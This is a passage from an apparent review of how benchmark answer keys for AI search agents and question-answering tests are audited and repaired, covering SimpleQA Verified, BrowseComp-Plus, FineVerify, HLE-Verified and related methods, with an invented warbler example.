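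DeepVerifier, the method that Wan and colleagues built from the WebAggregatorQA taxonomy, must determine on its own whether an answer is wrong. A language model summarises the run, looks for behaviour that matches a known type of failure, and writes up to three questions whose answers would confirm or refute the doubtful claims. For the answer "New World warblers", one question might be whether the publisher's page names a particular species. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the original agent tries again with feedback.

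Wan and colleagues measured how well the verifier separated right answers from wrong ones on the GAIA questions that require web browsing. The percentages they reported correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 correct ones. The verifier rejected 30 of the wrong answers, but also 10 of the correct ones. A judge that didn't look anything up rejected only six of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones.

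On the full set of GAIA questions, the agent's accuracy rose from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds of feedback, then slipped to about 59% after ten. On BrowseComp it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. Wan and colleagues didn't compare these results with those from retrying without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. They attribute the early peak to the verifier's mistakes. In later rounds the agent corrected fewer wrong answers but kept replacing some correct ones that the verifier had rejected.

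## Audits of benchmark answer keys

Most of the methods for correcting agents were tested against stored reference answers, some of which are faulty. A benchmark can cause an answer-type mismatch in several ways, shown here with the warbler photograph and the invented warden, Ada Pell.

| Flaw | Question | Reference answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question allows several levels of detail | "What is this bird?" | "golden-winged warbler" | "Warbler" answers the question but may fail |
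| The reference is more specific than the question | "Which family is this bird in?" | "New World warblers, genus *Vermivora*" | A reply naming only the family may fail |
| The reference is less specific than the question | "Which species is this?" | "warbler" | "Warbler" passes without naming a species |
| Several entities fit | "Which bird did Ada Pell write a book about?" | "golden-winged warbler" | If Pell wrote a second book, about the marsh wren, "marsh wren" is right but fails |

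An overly broad reference causes false acceptances, while the other flaws cause false rejections.

### How SimpleQA became SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified* by cutting SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and correcting some of those that remained. They also reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score at each stage.

| Stage | Questions left | F-score |
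|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
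| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Replace exact numbers with accepted ranges | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The researchers removed 3,108 questions for repetition, balance or publishers' preferences, and only 145 for ambiguity or conflicting sources.

The three cleaning stages raised the score by 4.4 points, from 54.0% to 58.4%. The researchers then removed 73 easy questions to make the test harder, and the score fell by 2.8 points to 55.6%. If Gemini had answered all 73 correctly, removing them would have lowered its score to about 55.4%, close to the reported figure, so the drop is not evidence about the quality of the answer key. Comparing only the first and last scores, 55.1% and 55.6%, would hide most of the effect of the cleaning.

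The 4.4 points may still overstate the effect of errors in the original benchmark. In earlier stages, the researchers preferentially kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Every model appears to fail a question with a wrong reference answer, so this preference probably raised the share of faulty questions in the set before the cleaning began.

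The selection of hard questions may also have affected comparisons between models. F-scores were lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, but 2.9 points higher for o4-mini. GPT-4o had helped to select the hard questions, and the two Claude models may share weaknesses with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Dates, numbers and unstable grades

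Adding numeric ranges is the easiest stage to interpret because the set of 1,073 questions did not change. The score rose by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers. SimpleQA's judge had required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues kept exact matching for small counts and fixed values, but allowed a margin of about 1% for most numbers between 51 and 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. Of the 201 numeric answers they classified, 89 needed an exact match, 84 had the 1% margin and 12 had the 5% margin. The other 16 were codes or errors rather than quantities.

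A range can also make a reference answer less specific than its question. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to a landmark, but the new key accepts any number within about 5%.

The correction closest to answer-type mismatch concerned dates. Some questions asked for a month and year but had a full date as the reference answer, while others asked for a full date but had a less specific reference. Haas and colleagues checked the sources and corrected these references during a manual review of the final 1,000 questions. They don't report how many references they changed or how the changes affected scores. Dates were the answers to 32.8% of the original questions, so even a low error rate could matter.

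A reference date that is too specific does less harm than one that is too vague, because under the judge's instructions a reply needs only the information the question asked for. No similar rule makes up for detail missing from the reference.

The researchers also stress-tested the grader. They collected replies from several models, had the original judge grade each one ten times with high randomness, and read the replies whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, claims that the information didn't exist, hedged replies, soft refusals, and correct replies with extra information.

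They then told the judge to ignore extra information and grade only the direct answer. A reply that lists several candidates must commit to one, or it counts as not attempted, so "Either a golden-winged or a blue-winged warbler" would earn no credit. Answers that name only a class, such as "warbler", weren't among the patterns they listed. But the test could only find inconsistent grades, so it would have missed a judge that wrongly rejected "warbler" all ten times.

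### BrowseComp's promise of one answer

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are hard to answer but have short answers that are easy to check. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *FINEVERIFY* that each question should have a single, indisputable answer. A question typically lists many conditions, and an agent has to find the one thing that meets them all.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, a report on training search agents, express a similar requirement for their own questions mathematically. If *C*ᵢ is the set of candidates that satisfy clue *i*, and *t* is the target, then:

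*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₘ = {*t*}

The symbol ∩ means "the members these sets have in common". The clues fail to identify a single answer if nothing satisfies all of them or if more than one thing does. Checking that the target fits is fairly easy, but showing that nothing else fits means ruling out every other candidate. Even when only one entity fits, it may have several names.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tell the judge that the reference answer is "precise and unambiguous" and instruct it not to argue for a different one. A judge that follows these instructions will reject a valid answer that differs from the reference. It will probably also reject "warbler" when the reference names a particular species of warbler.

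### Flaws that BrowseComp-Plus left out

BrowseComp-Plus pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can test agents without the live web. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its reference answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 supplied no usable evidence and 137 more with pages they couldn't download. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, of which 830 passed.

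Missing evidence was the most common reason questions failed the students' check, so the drop from 1,266 questions to 830 isn't an error rate. The researchers also excluded 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps. They removed only 13 because the answer format was ambiguous or several answers were valid. One of these asked for the username of a story's author, but three usernames shared the credit.

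They also found questions that were themselves wrong, but did not report how many. One question treated a book's author and an actor with the same name as the same person. This is an entity-linking mistake made by the question's writer rather than by a program.

Thirteen is probably an undercount of the ambiguous questions, because the students had to confirm that the evidence supported the reference answer, not search for other answers that fitted equally well.

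### How FineVerify finds rival answers

Zhao and colleagues designed FineVerify to choose the best of several answers from a search agent, but they also used it to audit 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. A language model first splits a question into separate conditions, about 13 on average for this benchmark. For each candidate answer, it then searches for evidence and marks each condition as supported, not found or contradicted. In the main version, the score is:

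score = number of supported conditions / total number of conditions

The conditions for the invented question about the marsh reserve would include that the reserve opened in 1962, that Ada Pell was its first warden, and that Pell wrote a book about the bird in the answer. If the reserve opened in 1963, even the reference answer would fail a condition, which would point to a faulty question. If Pell also wrote a book about the marsh wren, both "golden-winged warbler" and "marsh wren" could score 1, which would reveal a rival answer.

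To look for both patterns, the researchers examined cases where the agent gave the reference answer but FineVerify couldn't support every condition. They also generated several answers per question and checked them all, whereas FineVerify normally stops at the first perfect score. Two researchers independently reviewed each flagged case and counted it as an error only if both agreed.

They confirmed errors in 10 of the 200 questions:

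- **Four faulty questions.** One again confused two people with the same name, and another gave a building a much larger floor area than Wikipedia does.
- **Three questions with rival answers.** For example, one asked for a book by an author who had written two that fitted the description.
- **Three questions with unlisted names.** The alternative answers were other names for the same person or place.

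With a sample of this size, the rate of errors that this method can find is plausibly between about 3% and 9%. The true error rate may be higher, since FineVerify can miss flaws. If the reference is wrong and the agent finds only the right answer, neither pattern appears.

None of the ten cases involved a class answer, though the method could confuse a class answer with a rival. A book about golden-winged warblers is also about warblers, so "warbler" could score 1 unless the conditions require a species.

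Human review was necessary because FineVerify also made mistakes. In a separate check, people agreed with 256 of 266 judgements. Some disagreements arose because FineVerify had failed to find support for a correct answer, and others because it had marked a wrong answer as supported.

The human reviewers could also be too lenient. In one of the cases with unlisted names, the revised key accepts a bare initial when the question asks for a first name. An initial gives less information than a name, so this correction may have replaced a false rejection with a false acceptance.

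The audit also shows why checking a judge against people isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of their judge's decisions from their experiments and disagreed with only one. That check tests whether the judge compared a reply with the reference correctly, but not whether the reference itself is sound.

Rival answers and unlisted names affected six of the 200 questions, or 3%, so they could lower a score on this sample by at most 3 points. This matters when scores are close, as in Chen, Yuan and colleagues' comparison, where five leading models scored between 83.2% and 84.7% on the full BrowseComp.

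### The Bathys review

In their November 2026 report, Chen, Yuan and colleagues list eight BrowseComp questions whose reference answers caused trouble in grading their own agents. Two references contain misspelt names. Five more differ from an acceptable reply in punctuation, extra words, or the form or detail of a name. In one of these five, the reference is a brand, while the reply names a product and its parent company. The two differ in granularity, but the reply is more specific, so it isn't a class answer.

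The remaining question asks for an actor who went to a school founded in a certain decade, but doesn't specify the kind of school. If an acting school counts, a second actor also fits.

The researchers counted all the listed alternatives as correct. Eight questions are 0.6% of the benchmark, so this decision could raise a model's score by at most 0.6 points. The researchers listed problems they noticed during grading and didn't check every question, so the 0.6% isn't an estimate of BrowseComp's error rate. The difference between this figure and FineVerify's 5% probably reflects how thoroughly each team looked for errors.

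### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest of these revisions concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. For the revisions, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, language models suggested others, and a third group of experts chose the final version.

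Zhai and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark. The gains for individual models in their results range from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. On questions with a revised problem or answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. The seven models in the results table kept the same ranking, except that two of them were no longer tied.

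The old errors also made models look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. Strict grading of class answers could have a similar effect in WorldVQA.

Zhai and colleagues don't divide HLE's gain by kind of error, so none of it can be attributed to the type or specificity of answers. They do classify the faults in the answers, and incorrect answers made up 71% of these in chemistry, 78% in computer science, 80% in physics, 89% in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine. The rest were incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted.

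Faults of type or specificity would most naturally fall under "incomplete" or "ambiguous"; the "ambiguous" category also includes answers that don't match the required form. Together with formatting faults, these categories account for about 3% to 29% of answer faults, depending on the subject. These percentages can't be converted into points of accuracy, and part of the gain came from rewriting the questions.

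The gain may also be somewhat overestimated. Language models supplied possible corrections, so the new answers may lean towards those that models tend to produce, even though experts made the final decisions.

### Why audits find more false rejections

Auditors often start with replies that a grader marked wrong, because a strong model's failure suggests the benchmark may contain an error. This makes them more likely to find false rejections than false acceptances.

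Suppose a grader marks 700 of 1,000 replies correct. Auditors review only the 300 rejected replies, find that 30 were acceptable, and raise the score from 70% to 73%. If 20 of the 700 accepted replies were wrong, the true score is 71%. Each of the auditors' corrections was right, but they raised the score by three points instead of one because they did not check the accepted replies.

The audits above started in different places, so each would tend to miss different problems.

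| Audit | Where the auditors looked | What they would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Questions with conflicting sources, after favouring questions that models failed | True but overly broad references, apart from dates |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Evidence for the reference answer | Rival answers |
| FineVerify | Reference answers with unsupported conditions, and questions with several supported answers | References that are simply wrong |
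| Bathys | Problems noticed during grading | Wrong replies that the judge accepted |
| HLE-Verified | Every question, with extra attention to disagreements between models and the key | Wrong references that match models' usual mistakes |

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) choose questions for review in a less one-sided way, by comparing many models' results on each question. If the benchmark measures one general ability, models with higher overall scores should be more likely to get any given question right. A question on which weaker models do better than stronger ones is therefore suspicious.

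This pattern can reveal false acceptances as well as false rejections. One prompt in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the method helped an expert find 16 invalid questions that an earlier audit had missed. Across nine benchmarks, people confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions.

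The method would probably flag a question whose reference answer is "warbler" if strong models answered "golden-winged warbler" and were marked wrong. It would be less useful if the judge accepted both answers, because strong and weak models would all pass. It also needs results from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. They mostly studied exam-style tests and didn't count reference answers that name a class, such as "warbler".

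A simpler safeguard is to review a random sample of accepted replies alongside the rejected ones. The auditors could then estimate how often replies are wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected, and correct the score for both kinds of error.

### Repairing an answer key

The most direct repair is to state the required level of detail in the question, for example "species required". Replies at a different level were rare when Calderon and colleagues specified the level in their questions, which is some evidence that this works. But no audit compared the same questions with and without such wording, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

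Listing aliases would fix the 3 of 200 questions in which Zhao and colleagues found unlisted names, provided the list excludes vaguer answers such as a bare initial. Aliases would help more with exact match, which would reject equivalent names and small spelling mistakes, than with the judge in the Bathys review, which already accepted both. For numbers, accepted ranges have the clearest measured effect, the 1.9 points in SimpleQA Verified.

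Benchmarks can also store coarser answers separately, as GRANOLA does, and report one score for answers at the required level of detail and another for answers at any accepted level. With ordinary decoding, the two scores for PaLM 2-L would differ by 5.6 points.

Benchmark builders can also publish the questions whose answers they couldn't settle. Zhai and colleagues released HLE's 689 uncertain questions with the reason for each doubt and the kind of expert needed to resolve it. There is no evidence yet of how much this improves scoring, but a shared list would let researchers apply the same corrections to every model. Otherwise, one team may accept an alternative answer that another rejects.

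Publishing disputed questions in full can contaminate the test, because search agents may find the answers online. During their tests, Chen, Yuan and colleagues blocked pages that revealed benchmark answers. Yet their paper prints one complete question with its reference answer, and Zhao and colleagues print all ten of theirs. A public list could instead give each question's number and type of flaw, and an encrypted file could hold the corrected answers for graders.
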